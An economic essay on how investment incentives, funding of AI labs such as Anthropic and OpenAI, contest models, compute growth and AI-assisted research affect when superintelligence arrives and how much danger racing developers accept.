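Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started their company in 2021 "with their own ideas about how to develop artificial intelligence" (ABC News, *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, 2026). Jaan Tallinn led its first large funding round, of $124 million. Most of the $580 million it raised in 2022 came from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. Both men had donated to work on AI risk, so they may have wanted more than a financial return. Later money came increasingly from ordinary investors and from Amazon and Google, which also sell Anthropic computing power.

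Anthropic raised $65 billion privately in May 2026, at a valuation of $965 billion, and sold shares to the public in November. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) put the initial public sale at a record $81.3 billion. Anthropic (2026) then announced that the banks had bought another 147 million shares at the offer price. Adding those shares and a $26 billion private sale to the initial amount, and excluding shares sold by existing owners, brings Anthropic's proceeds to about $117 billion.

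Anthropic has five classes of shares, and buyers got a claim on the profits but little say in the company. *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026) sums this up by saying that investors pay but don't decide. The company is a public benefit corporation, whose stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) expects it to spend its first years on the stock market asking for patience while it uses up billions of dollars.

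Hanson was right about how such companies start. OpenAI and Anthropic did their early, most speculative research without public shareholders. OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026 but said it might wait, because some of what it wanted to do was "likely easier as a private company". But an analyst quoted in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026) saw few other places where the company could find enough capital.

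Hanson was less right about public shareholders avoiding risky projects. They bought Anthropic's shares even though the company expected to need their patience, perhaps because it already had billions of dollars in sales. Who controls a company seems to matter more than whether it is publicly traded. Google's founders could protect DeepMind inside a public company, much as a private owner could have. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had a single controlling shareholder of the kind he described, but both limited investors' power by other means.

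### The hedge fund and the company with nothing to sell

DeepSeek is the closest match to both Hanson's forecast and Tyler's second choice. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, ran High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that traded shares by computer. High-Flyer had bought about 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips by the time it set up DeepSeek as a separate AI laboratory in 2023. Trading profits paid for the research, and DeepSeek had no outside investors at first, so Liang could give models away without having to convince a fund manager that this would make money.

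DeepSeek became known for language models. Trading helped mainly because it had already paid for chips and for engineers who knew how to use them. Tyler had imagined instead that the problem of trading might itself drive the development of intelligent machines.

Safe Superintelligence went further in separating research from sales. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded it with two colleagues in June 2024 and said that its first product would be a safe superintelligence. The company proposed to avoid Tyler's conflict by not serving customers until then. Investors put in $1 billion that September and valued the company at $32 billion by April 2025, though it had sold nothing.

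The investors didn't need to believe that success was likely for that price to make sense. In the earlier example of a $100 trillion machine, a ten-year wait and a 10% discount rate, the company needed about a 4% chance of being first if it would keep 2% of the value, or less than 0.2% if it would keep half. Further spending would raise the required chance in both cases. The investors could also hope to sell their shares, or the company, long before anybody built superintelligence, which is how DeepMind's early investors had made their money.

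### Governments

Tyler's doubts about governments look justified so far, at least for publicly known projects. Japan's government spent about ¥54 billion between 1982 and 1992 on the Fifth Generation project to develop new computers for AI. The project produced useful research and trained engineers, but no general problem solver. In 2013 the European Union announced a billion euros for the Human Brain Project, which was to build detailed models of the brain. It ended ten years later without emulating a human brain, so government money has not yet produced Miller's bots.

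Other state money reaches AI through companies. Zhipu, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, came out of Tsinghua University and has taken investment from several local governments, which want jobs and a local technology industry as well as a return. Funds owned by Abu Dhabi and Qatar have bought shares in American developers. Governments in the United States and Canada funded academic research on neural networks, the kind of program behind today's models, long before it could make much money. This fits Tyler's view of what governments do best.

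The big cloud companies have spent the most so far, although Miller expected governments to spend trillions. Governments may still take over if they come to see AI as essential to their power, and a secret project could already be larger than anyone outside it knows. But a state laboratory would have to compete with companies for chips and for people they pay extremely well.

### Have coding agents removed Tyler's conflict?

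A coding agent is an AI system that writes, runs and corrects software with little help. It nearly fits Tyler's third clue, since it turns a description of a program into working code, but it is also easy to sell. Anthropic announced in December 2025 that its coding agent, Claude Code, had reached $1 billion in annualised revenue six months after its general release. Software also fits Tyler's second clue, because an agent can run a program and get any errors back within seconds.

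An AI developer can now use one product, such as a coding agent, to earn money, test quickly and work on a skill that helps to build AI. When the agent gets better at finding bugs, the developer's own engineers can use it the same day as customers.

Some of the conflict remains, however. Most paying customers want to maintain a website or an accounting system, and that work teaches a model little about inventing new ways for machines to learn. An AI researcher also has to decide which experiments to run and whether to believe the results. In Epoch's trial, GPT-6 Astra mistook its own failed runs for a discovery. Testing a new idea may also require training a large model for weeks, which is closer to Tyler's slow robots than to his game of Go.

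Customers and researchers also compete for the same chips and engineers. Suppose a developer can assign a team to a product that will earn $10 billion and bring superintelligence forward by one month, or to research that will earn nothing and bring it forward by four months. In the ten-year example, one month is worth about $1.3 billion to a builder with a 2% share and $32 billion to a builder with a 50% share:

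| Choice | Value at a 2% share | Value at a 50% share |
|---|---|---|
| Product | $11.3 billion | $42 billion |
| Research | $5 billion | $129 billion |

The first builder should choose the product and the second should choose the research. Coding agents narrow the gap between the two projects because they are a product that also helps somewhat with the research. But if customers want something else, a company that expects to keep little of superintelligence's value will still build what they want. A company that can't raise more capital may have to do the same, even if it expects to keep half of that value.

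### Reasons other than profit

Tyler expected the first company with superintelligence to grow until competition authorities stopped it, then expand into other markets until it met their limits too. He thought much would then depend on its makers' intentions and values. Those intentions and values also affect who starts such a company.

Some founders and funders wanted AI in safer hands. In 2015 Altman wrote to Elon Musk, who later helped him found OpenAI, that if people were going to develop AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Anthropic's founders had their own disagreements with OpenAI, and Sutskever's new company put "safe" in its name. People who worry about safety may therefore enter the race and add to the number of competitors, even though each of them would prefer a slower race.

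Scientific ambition has a similar effect. Researchers who want to understand intelligence, or to create it themselves, may accept less money than they could earn elsewhere, or refuse to work for a company that only wants a chatbot. Miller's prestige-seekers are another example. The proofs that OpenAI and Anthropic gave away might also reflect this ambition, though they were good advertising too.

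A promise to benefit humanity can help a company hire people and calm regulators, so what people give up is better evidence of their motives than what they say. OpenAI's donors gave up their money, and its first investors accepted a limit on their profits. But OpenAI removed the limit when it needed more capital than investors would provide under it. Musk sued to undo OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit business, but a judge dismissed the case in May 2026 after a jury found that he had sued too late, O'Brien reports. The verdict therefore didn't settle whether the conversion was faithful to OpenAI's original purpose.

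Profit seems to have mattered more to how large an organisation grew than to whether it was founded. The $117 billion that Anthropic received in November 2026 is about 900 times what OpenAI's non-profit collected in donations. A few people who cared about safety or science could start a laboratory with the smaller sum, but nobody has found donors willing to pay for a frontier developer's data centres. National power is the only other motive backed by that much money, and in 2026 most governments were still buying AI from companies or investing in those companies.

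## How much sooner does the money make superintelligence arrive?

A bigger prize makes superintelligence arrive sooner only if it leads people to spend more and the extra spending speeds up the research. It is fairly easy to show that a bigger prize attracts more money. The money's effect on the arrival date is much less certain, because developers can buy chips more easily than good ideas. By the end of 2026, though, they could also pay for AI systems to do part of the research.

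### A contest in which everyone pays

In a race to build superintelligence, every developer pays for its own research, but only the winner collects. Economists call this an all-pay contest. In the simplest version, a developer's chance of winning equals its share of everyone's spending, so a developer that accounts for a quarter of the spending has a one-in-four chance.

A developer that spends x while its rivals together spend y can expect a profit of prize × x ÷ (x + y) − x. One more dollar adds prize × y ÷ (x + y)² to its expected winnings, and the developer stops spending when that falls to $1. With n equal rivals, y is (n − 1) times x, which gives:

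**each rival's spending = prize × (n − 1) ÷ n²**

The prize is the present value of what the winner would keep, not the machine's total value. Four rivals for a $10 trillion prize would spend $1.875 trillion each, or $7.5 trillion together. Each would win $2.5 trillion on average, so entering looks worthwhile to all four, even though three of them will lose everything they spend.

| Rivals for a $10 trillion prize | Each spends | All spend together | Each one's expected profit |
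|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2.5 trillion | $5 trillion | $2.5 trillion |
| 4 | $1.875 trillion | $7.5 trillion | $625 billion |
| 10 | $0.9 trillion | $9 trillion | $100 billion |

Doubling the prize doubles every figure in the table. Adding rivals raises total spending but lowers what each one spends. If rivals learn nothing from one another, the leader has only its own research to build on, so ten rivals could take longer to reach superintelligence than two would.

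In the earlier example of five builders who would keep 2% of a $100 trillion machine after a ten-year wait, the prize is $771 billion. Under the formula, each would spend $123 billion, for a total of $617 billion. Four cloud companies plan to spend more than that total on equipment in 2026 alone, though much of the equipment will serve ordinary customers.

This version of the contest leaves out time and assumes that somebody always wins, even if every rival spends only one dollar. It therefore gives an estimate of how much money a prize attracts, but not of whether that money is enough to build superintelligence.

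### Why few teams would enter

The economists Wim Naudé and Nicola Dimitri added the difficulty of the research. They describe their results in plain language in a column (Naudé and Dimitri, in *‘Artificial general intelligence’, economic development and public policy*). In their model:

**chance of winning = a × own spending ÷ (b + everyone's spending)**

Here a is the best chance that a team's technology could ever give it, and b measures how hard the research is for that team. If b is large, even a team without rivals has to spend a lot to get close to a. Each team wants the best chance of winning that it can get without expecting to lose money, rather than the most profit.

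Each team then has a limit of prize × a − b. Once total spending by all teams passes a team's limit, that team expects to lose money. The team with the highest limit spends up to it, and the others stay out.

Suppose two developers compete for a prize of $10 trillion, and b is $1 trillion for both. The stronger developer has an a of 40% and a limit of $3 trillion, while the weaker one has an a of 30% and a limit of $2 trillion. The stronger developer spends $3 trillion, the weaker one spends nothing, and there is a 30% chance that anyone builds superintelligence.

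Naudé and Dimitri concluded that few teams are ever likely to compete, which they found reassuring because more teams would be harder to control. In 2026 there were only a handful of frontier developers, but more than one. The model allows this if several teams have the same limit, or if the strongest team cares about profit. In the example, a stronger developer that maximised profit would spend only $750 billion, so the weaker one, which only wants to be first, could enter and spend $1.25 trillion. The combined chance of success falls to 22.5%, and the weaker developer becomes more likely to win than the stronger one.

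A team may also win an intermediate prize by building something short of AGI that it can sell. Suppose this lesser machine is worth $2 trillion, and the stronger developer has at best a 50% chance of building it but not AGI. The developer's limit rises from $3 trillion to $4 trillion, so it spends a third more, but its chance of building AGI rises only from 30% to 32%. It was already spending three times b, and in this model each extra dollar adds less to the chance of success than the last. For the same reason, if the tax that Naudé and Dimitri recommend took 25% of the main prize, the developer would spend a third less, but its chance of building AGI would fall only from 30% to about 27%.

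Intermediate prizes have become large. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that frontier companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an eightfold yearly rate in the part of 2026 he covers. He points out that this revenue pays for more computing power, which helps bring in more revenue. But revenue can stall, as OpenAI's did in the autumn.

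Spending can also outgrow the income that funds it. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page included a forecast that, from the third quarter onward, five large cloud companies would spend more on equipment and buildings than their operations brought in. To keep expanding, they would then have to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares, so investors' beliefs about the eventual payoff would matter more.

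### What money buys quickly, and what it doesn't

A single developer can increase its spending on computing power very quickly. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI's spending has grown about threefold a year.

The world's computing power as a whole can't grow that fast. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of newly sold AI chips had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown weren't statistically significant and may only have reflected a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips. A developer whose computing grows fourfold while the supply grows 2.5-fold is getting a larger share of the chips. This moves it ahead of its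 rivals, but superintelligence arrives sooner only if the developer makes better use of those chips than their other buyers would have.

New chip factories and power stations take years to build, so a higher price today mostly decides who gets the existing output. The supply of skilled staff is also limited in the short run. A developer that doubles its pay offers can hire another developer's best researchers, but doubling the number of people who are good at this work will take a long time.

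To estimate what extra computing does for research, Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, borrows a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

**speed of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45**

Research needs both ideas and computers to test them. If the exponents assumed for these two inputs are about right, doubling both doubles the speed of research, but doubling only the computing makes it 37% faster.

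Suppose the prize doubles and developers double their spending, but the extra money only buys them twice as much computing. If superintelligence requires only software progress, a ten-year wait shrinks to 7.3 years. The earlier date raises the prize's present value, which attracts more spending. At a discount rate of 10%, the wait settles at about 6.2 years. By this rough estimate, doubling the prize could shorten the wait by more than a third but less than half.

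Developers also keep using chips they have already paid for, even if the expected prize for building superintelligence first shrinks. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the computing assigned to Astra-class models in its reinforcement learning work (training by trial and reward) fell by 59% in a week. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a post from September, reports that about 85% of that computing went straight to other models. If investors became gloomier about superintelligence, spending on new chips might fall quickly, but the research would slow much more gradually.

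### How much comes from better methods?

A developer can also get more from the chips it already has. Ho and colleagues (2025) estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so developers can reach the same ability a year later with about a sixth of the computing. Over a longer period, since 2020, the computing used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year, Epoch AI estimates.

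If the two gains multiply, effective computing grows about thirtyfold a year. At that pace, a developer that suddenly used ten times as much computing on a training run would get a model about eight months early. Doubling the computing would get the model about ten weeks early.

Growth that lasts for years has a bigger effect. Suppose superintelligence needed a million times the effective computing of today's best models. Nobody knows the real figure, or whether any amount would be enough with present methods, but the example shows how much the growth of computing contributes:

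| Yearly growth in training computing | Yearly gain in efficiency | Years to a millionfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 6-fold | 4.1 |
| 2.5-fold | 6-fold | 5.1 |
| None | 6-fold | 7.7 |
| None | 3-fold | 12.6 |

Halving the growth rate of training compute delays superintelligence by one year. Stopping that growth delays it by more than three and a half years if efficiency keeps improving as fast as before, and by eight and a half if the improvement slows to threefold a year.

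Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which the company published in December 2026, that better algorithms had contributed most of the recent growth in model capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that were among the most capable in the world. Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4, the largest known training run on its list, took about 5 × 10^26.

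Anthropic's statement covers only "most" of its models, and a reader's reply in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) points out that the largest, such as Mythos and Fable, may well have taken more computing. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, also believes that the company trains models more efficiently than its competitors, according to a Chinese report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). If he is right, other developers need more computing than Anthropic reports using.

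Money still matters. Anthropic was spending nearly $10 billion a quarter on computing and infrastructure while it trained these fairly small models. Some of that computing served customers, and some ran the experiments that led to better methods. Kaplan calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Money not spent on a bigger training run can pay for the many smaller runs that make the next one efficient. The sixfold figure in the bottom half of the table is therefore probably optimistic, since researchers who got no more computing would find fewer improvements.

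### When AI does the research

I. J. Good expected machines to design better machines. Developers in 2026 already use AI for much of AI development and have begun to measure the effect.

In mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 working days of AI agents' time for every day of human work, and running more experiments per person than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. OpenAI did not conclude that research had become three times as fast. People had to step in at least once in more than half of the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours. The researchers also had more computing power than before, which would have led to more experiments anyway. They still made nearly all the high-level plans.

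A November follow-up, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), reports that in October agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their success varied widely with the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents failed 75% of the time on complex code for running models.

This unevenness limits the gain, much as physical work limits what a purely mental machine can add to the economy. A commenter on an essay by Thomas Kwa applies the same reasoning to researchers who spend half their time coding. If coding became ten times as fast, they would finish 1.8 times as much work, and even if coding took no time, their output would only double.

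But the agents let a developer buy research labour in a way it couldn't before. By October the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. In Tadepalli's formula, a developer that can double both its research computing and its labour, by renting agents, gets twice the speed instead of 37% more. But the agents also compete with experiments for chips.

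Staff from METR, an outside group that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, reviewed internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate as 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

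The estimate depends on how METR handled the data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. Either Anthropic has sped up more than its rivals, or Anthropic's own index exaggerates the change.

METR guessed that AI's help accounted for about 80% of the speed-up, but Tadepalli puts AI's share below half. He argues that if agents make researchers more productive, the developer has a strong reason to buy more computing to test the extra ideas, so part of the speed-up should be attributed to that computing. This dispute matters for regulators, who could restrict research computing, but less for the effect of money, because developers pay for both the agents and the computing.

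In October, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own work, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal index of ability had risen at a steady rate. Google DeepMind credited Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend result to more computing and investment. Yet Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, said in an interview published by The News International on 29 November that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains.

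Both statements may be true. The October report covered a trend over a longer period, and the interview came after Google had released several models in quick succession. A steady index could also hide a growing contribution from AI if people were finding it harder to make further improvements without its help. But an interview is weaker evidence than a measurement, and an executive of a company that sells AI has a reason to praise what it can do. Google DeepMind's steady trend also fits METR's lower figure of 1.4 better than its higher figure of 1.9.

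### Can anyone infer a date?

Suppose that superintelligence would have been ten years away at the pace of 2024 and 2025. The wait then depends on which speed-up is real and whether it continues:

| Pace from now on | Wait |
|---|---|
| No faster than before | 10 years |
| 1.4 times as fast, without further change | 7.1 years |
| 1.9 times as fast, without further change | 5.3 years |
| Twice as fast in the first year, then doubling every year | 2.5 years |

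The last row describes the start of an intelligence explosion, a possibility that some readers of METR's report took very seriously. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in the assessment, wrote that naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds (Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz stressed METR's finding that no bottleneck was in sight, and suggested that AI might take over its own improvement during 2027 (Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

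Such an extrapolation depends on at least two unknowns. The first is how far away superintelligence is on the index's scale. METR measured progress on tasks with clear answers, and models could start improving twice as fast on such tasks while still improving slowly at choosing research questions or running a company. The second is whether each improvement makes the next one easier by as much as the last did.

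A single doubling in the pace of progress is weak evidence that AI is speeding up its own development. Epoch AI found that progress on its index had already sped up by about 90% in April 2024, when AI was doing little of the research. That was roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and put more effort into reinforcement learning. A new method can double the pace of progress for a couple of years and then stop helping. METR believes that causes other than AI contributed to the speed-up of late 2025.

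The evidence allows better estimates of how much spending would change the arrival date of superintelligence than of the date itself. If investors doubled or halved their spending, the date would probably move by months in the near term and by a few years if the change lasted. This holds whether superintelligence would otherwise have taken six years or twenty, although over a longer period the money has more time to make a difference. The estimate would be wrong if the research needed an insight that more experiments wouldn't help to find. In that case, extra money might hardly bring the date forward.

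### What rivalry wastes

Four rivals spending $1.875 trillion each achieve less than one project with $7.5 trillion could, because they pay separately to find many of the same improvements and run many of the same failed experiments. In Tadepalli's formula, a project with four times the research computing of one rival and the same staff would work about 1.9 times as fast.

A single builder might not spend that much. With no rival to beat, it would pay only to get the machine sooner. At a discount rate of 10%, getting a $10 trillion prize one year earlier is worth about $1 trillion, so the builder would still have a strong reason to hurry, but a weaker one than a developer that could lose everything by coming second.

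Duplication also has some value when nobody knows which approach will work. If four developers try different methods and each has an independent 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 59%. If all four copy the leader's method, that chance may be barely above 20%. Since rivals hire each other's staff and study each other's products, the real figure is probably in between.

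Secrecy makes the waste worse. Developers usually keep the size of their training runs to themselves, and McCandlish admitted that publishing Anthropic's figures would put it at some disadvantage to competitors, 凤凰网 reports. METR reports that Anthropic also removed from the published assessment most of the evidence METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers". If that description is accurate, other developers are now spending money to rediscover what Anthropic knows, and Anthropic is presumably doing the same with their secrets.

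The prize can slow research as well as speed it up, because it gives companies a reason to keep their discoveries secret. Google published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI and others built on it within a few years. A company that expected the next such idea to determine who wins $10 trillion would be much less likely to publish it, and everyone else might have to wait until an employee left or a second laboratory made the same discovery.

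## Does the size of the prize lead investors to accept too much danger?

Duplicated experiments waste the investors' own money, but a dangerous machine could also kill people who had no say in building it. Investors will accept too much danger if they expect much of the gain from hurrying but little of the harm. This could happen because they ignore outcomes in which money is useless, or because each rival concludes that holding back would change nothing.

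### Miller's three outcomes

In his 2012 chapter on companies that might make money worthless, Miller considered three outcomes for such a firm. It may lose its investors' money, make them rich, or cause what he called a "foom", which would destroy the value of money by ending scarcity, creating a strange world without money, or exterminating humanity. Investors' shares would be useless even if the foom created a utopia.

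Miller told the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that people should be willing to bet everything they own that a huge asteroid will miss the Earth, because losing the bet won't matter if the asteroid hits. An investor can reason the same way about a dangerous AI firm.

Suppose a firm can choose between two research plans. Each has a 5% chance of returning ten times the investment, but most of Plan B's failures are catastrophes:

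| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold return | 5% | 5% |
| Ordinary failure | 95% | 35% |
| Catastrophe | None | 60% |
| Average return per dollar, counting every outcome | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Average return per dollar where money survives | $0.50 | $1.25 |

An investor who counts only the outcomes in which money still has value gives Plan B a 5-in-40 chance of the tenfold return. If a safe bond only repays the dollar invested, that investor will reject Plan A and fund Plan B, even though B makes no more money than A and will probably kill everyone.

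Plan B looks attractive because the catastrophe would wipe out the bond too. If the firm chooses Plan B, the bond is worth only 40 cents on average, while the firm's shares are worth 50 cents.

But people can also spend the dollar. Anyone who expected a 60% chance of catastrophe would have good reason to spend most of their money now, which is why Chow and colleagues thought fear of extinction should raise interest rates. An investor who didn't believe in the catastrophe would see no difference between the plans and fund neither. Plan B therefore appeals most to people who believe in the danger but have to invest anyway, such as pension fund managers.

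Miller thought such incentives might even lead a firm to make its software incompatible with a framework for friendly AGI. But he said in a note that the firm might adopt the framework if doing so made failure less likely. Work that makes a machine follow instructions more reliably, for example, can make it both safer and easier to sell.

### Would refusing to invest help?

Luke Muehlhauser, who interviewed Miller for MIRI, objected that investors can't stop an asteroid but can refuse to fund a dangerous company. Miller answered with a story about a mine that probably contains mithril, the precious metal in Tolkien's novels. Digging might also wake a Balrog, a monster that would destroy civilisation. The mine's promoter tells each investor that others will pay for the digging, since many of them don't believe in Balrogs. The promoter adds that if this company fails, another will dig, and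 that some country will eventually want the metal for its army. On this argument, each investor faces the same danger whether or not they invest, so they may as well share the profits.

A selfish investor's choice depends on how much their own refusal would lower the chance of catastrophe. Suppose someone with $1 million to invest values their own survival at $10 million. If Plan B is going ahead anyway, its shares are worth $100,000 more to them than bonds. Refusing is the better choice only if it has more than about a 1.5% chance of stopping the project. Someone who put $1 million into Anthropic's $81 billion public offering supplied about one part in 81,000 of the money, and could hardly have expected a refusal to stop anything. A refusal by the main backer of a start-up's first funding round might well have stopped the project.

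Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. The investors may have reasoned as Miller described, or they may not have believed the warning.

In his printed reply to Miller, Robin Hanson agreed that a share price reflects returns only in worlds where money still has value, while people care about the other worlds too. But he called Miller's assumptions "quite extreme, and quite unlikely", because Miller imagined one public company building the whole system and remaking the world before anyone could react. Hanson also thought a controlling shareholder, which most private firms have, would probably take into account the worlds where money is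 worthless.

Miller conceded that the history of technology supports Hanson, and that his own analysis is worthless to anyone who thinks a foom is unlikely enough. He still saw a significant chance of one, in which an AGI able to alter and test its own code would go from human level to something vastly smarter within days. Companies have improved their models over months rather than days, but that pace may not hold if a machine can do all the research itself.

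Hanson said he would have been more interested in market failures under less extreme circumstances. Limited liability creates one, since shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares. A company worth $2 trillion that caused $1,000 trillion of damage could pay for at most 0.2% of it, even if a court still existed to order payment.

A builder also keeps only part of the benefit, which pushes it toward caution. Investors accept too much danger when they bear a smaller fraction of the harm than they keep of the benefit. If the same company keeps 2% of its machine's value but would lose everything in a $10 trillion accident, it bears 20% of the harm and may be too cautious. In the $1,000 trillion catastrophe, it would bear only 0.2% of the harm, so it would be too reckless.

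Racing makes the recklessness worse. In the earlier example of a $100 trillion machine, getting the machine a month earlier is worth about $0.8 trillion to the world. If finishing a month before a rival wins a company $1 trillion that the rival would otherwise have earned, the company gains more from hurrying than the world does.

### Giving up safety for speed

In 2016, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race to build superintelligence. Each team has some ability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its machine will be safe. More safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus safety wins. If the winner's machine is unsafe, everyone gets nothing.

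When the teams know nothing about anyone's ability, including their own, they all choose the same level:

**safety = μ ÷ (n × e)**

Here n is the number of teams. The enmity, e, measures how much a team minds a rival's safe victory, from 0 if it doesn't mind to 1 if it considers that as bad as a disaster. The range of ability, μ, is measured in units of safety. If μ is 1, the most able possible team could be completely safe and still tie with the least able team that takes no precautions. A result above 1 means complete safety.

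When the teams know everyone's ability, the strongest team chooses:

**safety = its lead over the second team ÷ e**

Suppose the enmity is 1 and the strongest team leads by 0.2. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team could win by choosing a level just under 0.3. That would give the second team almost a 30% chance of a safe victory, which it prefers to certain defeat. The leader can prevent this only by cutting its own level to 0.2.

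These are the chances of disaster with an enmity of 1:

| Teams | μ = 1, nothing known | μ = 1, everything known | μ = 4, nothing known | μ = 4, everything known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 0% | 23% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% | 20% | 45% |
| 10 | 90% | 91% | 60% | 65% |

More teams make the race closer and therefore more dangerous. Information also makes it more dangerous, because a leader who learns that a rival is close behind cuts safety sharply. A leader far ahead can be careful, but such leads are rare when there are enough teams. The danger falls when ability matters more than risk-taking, as in the two right-hand columns, or when teams care less about losing to a rival. With five teams, a μ of 1 and no information, halving the enmity lowers the chance of disaster from 80% to 60%.

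The size of the prize appears in neither formula. If winning and losing safely both became ten times as valuable, the teams would behave as before. They take more risks only if winning gains value compared with losing safely. The model also treats ability as fixed, but a company can increase its ability by buying more computing and hiring more researchers, as it would in a spending contest. RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon likewise object that the model leaves out the incentives behind investment.

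### The suicide region

Another model looks at the moment when two rivals each have a machine ready to deploy. In a paper first posted in December 2025, Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives these payoffs:

**leader's payoff = (1 − S) × π × V − (1 − π) × D − I**

**follower's payoff = S × π × V − (1 − π) × D**

V is the value of a safe machine, S is the follower's share of it, and π is the chance that the machine is safe. D is each rival's loss from a catastrophe, and I is the cost of deployment. Both rivals lose D if the machine is unsafe, so the catastrophe term is the same in the formulas for leading and following, and it cancels when a rival compares them.

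A rival will prefer to lead once V is above the first of the limits below, but can expect a profit only once V is above the second. Between them is what Tan calls the "suicide region", where rivals deploy despite an expected loss:

**I ÷ ((1 − 2S) × π) < V < (I + (1 − π) × D) ÷ ((1 − S) × π)**

Suppose that the follower gets no share of the machine's value, the machine has an 80% chance of being safe, a catastrophe would cost each rival $100 trillion, and deployment costs $1 trillion. The rivals then race to deploy at an expected loss if the machine is worth between $1.25 trillion and $26.25 trillion. If it is worth $10 trillion, for example, the leader can expect to lose $13 trillion, but the follower can expect to lose $20 trillion, so each rival tries to deploy first.

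If the catastrophe cost ten times as much, the upper limit would rise to about $251 trillion but the lower limit would not change, so a worse catastrophe would not make the rivals more cautious. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a country that holds back keeps the peace, so a more destructive war is a stronger reason not to start one.

A developer that believes its machine is safer than its rival's has a further reason to hurry, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". It equals D multiplied by the difference between the two machines' chances of being safe. If the developer thinks its own machine has an 85% chance of being safe and its rival's has an 80% chance, the premium is $5 trillion in this example. The developer would then want to deploy first even if the machine earned nothing. In this case, a worse potential catastrophe makes the developer hurry more.

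These results depend on how Tan defines the follower's payoff, which assumes that somebody else has deployed. Tan justifies this assumption by treating the race as already under way, with the rival's acceleration as the default. The danger therefore cancels out only for someone who is sure that the other side won't stop. If both rivals wait, neither suffers the catastrophe, and each is $13 trillion better off than a leader would be.

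### When holding back pays

A model from RAND includes the possibility that both sides hold back. In Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, two countries each choose between normal and accelerated development. The first to reach AGI gets A and the second gets B. If either accelerates, both bear an expected cost of c. A country that develops at the normal pace while the other accelerates has a chance x of being first, which is below one half. Each country will accelerate whatever the other does if:

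**(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c**

Suppose first place is worth $10 trillion, second place is worth $2 trillion and x is 20%. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first from 50% to 80%, which is worth $2.4 trillion. If the expected cost of accelerating is below that, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which both accelerate although both would be better off if neither did. If the expected cost is $2.4 trillion or more, as it would be with a 2.4% chance of a $100 trillion catastrophe, neither country gains by being the first to break an agreement to hold back.

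The size of the prize matters here because doubling the gap between first and second place doubles the danger needed to make restraint stable. Even when restraint is stable, racing is stable too, because a country that expects its rival to accelerate does better by also accelerating. Abraham and colleagues therefore emphasize ways for each country to check what the other is doing.

Checking a rival's progress could backfire late in a race. Tan expects that proof of a rival's slow progress would let a leader take time over safety, but that a country might rush out an unsafe machine if it saw that its rival was about to finish. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's result about information suggests the same problem.

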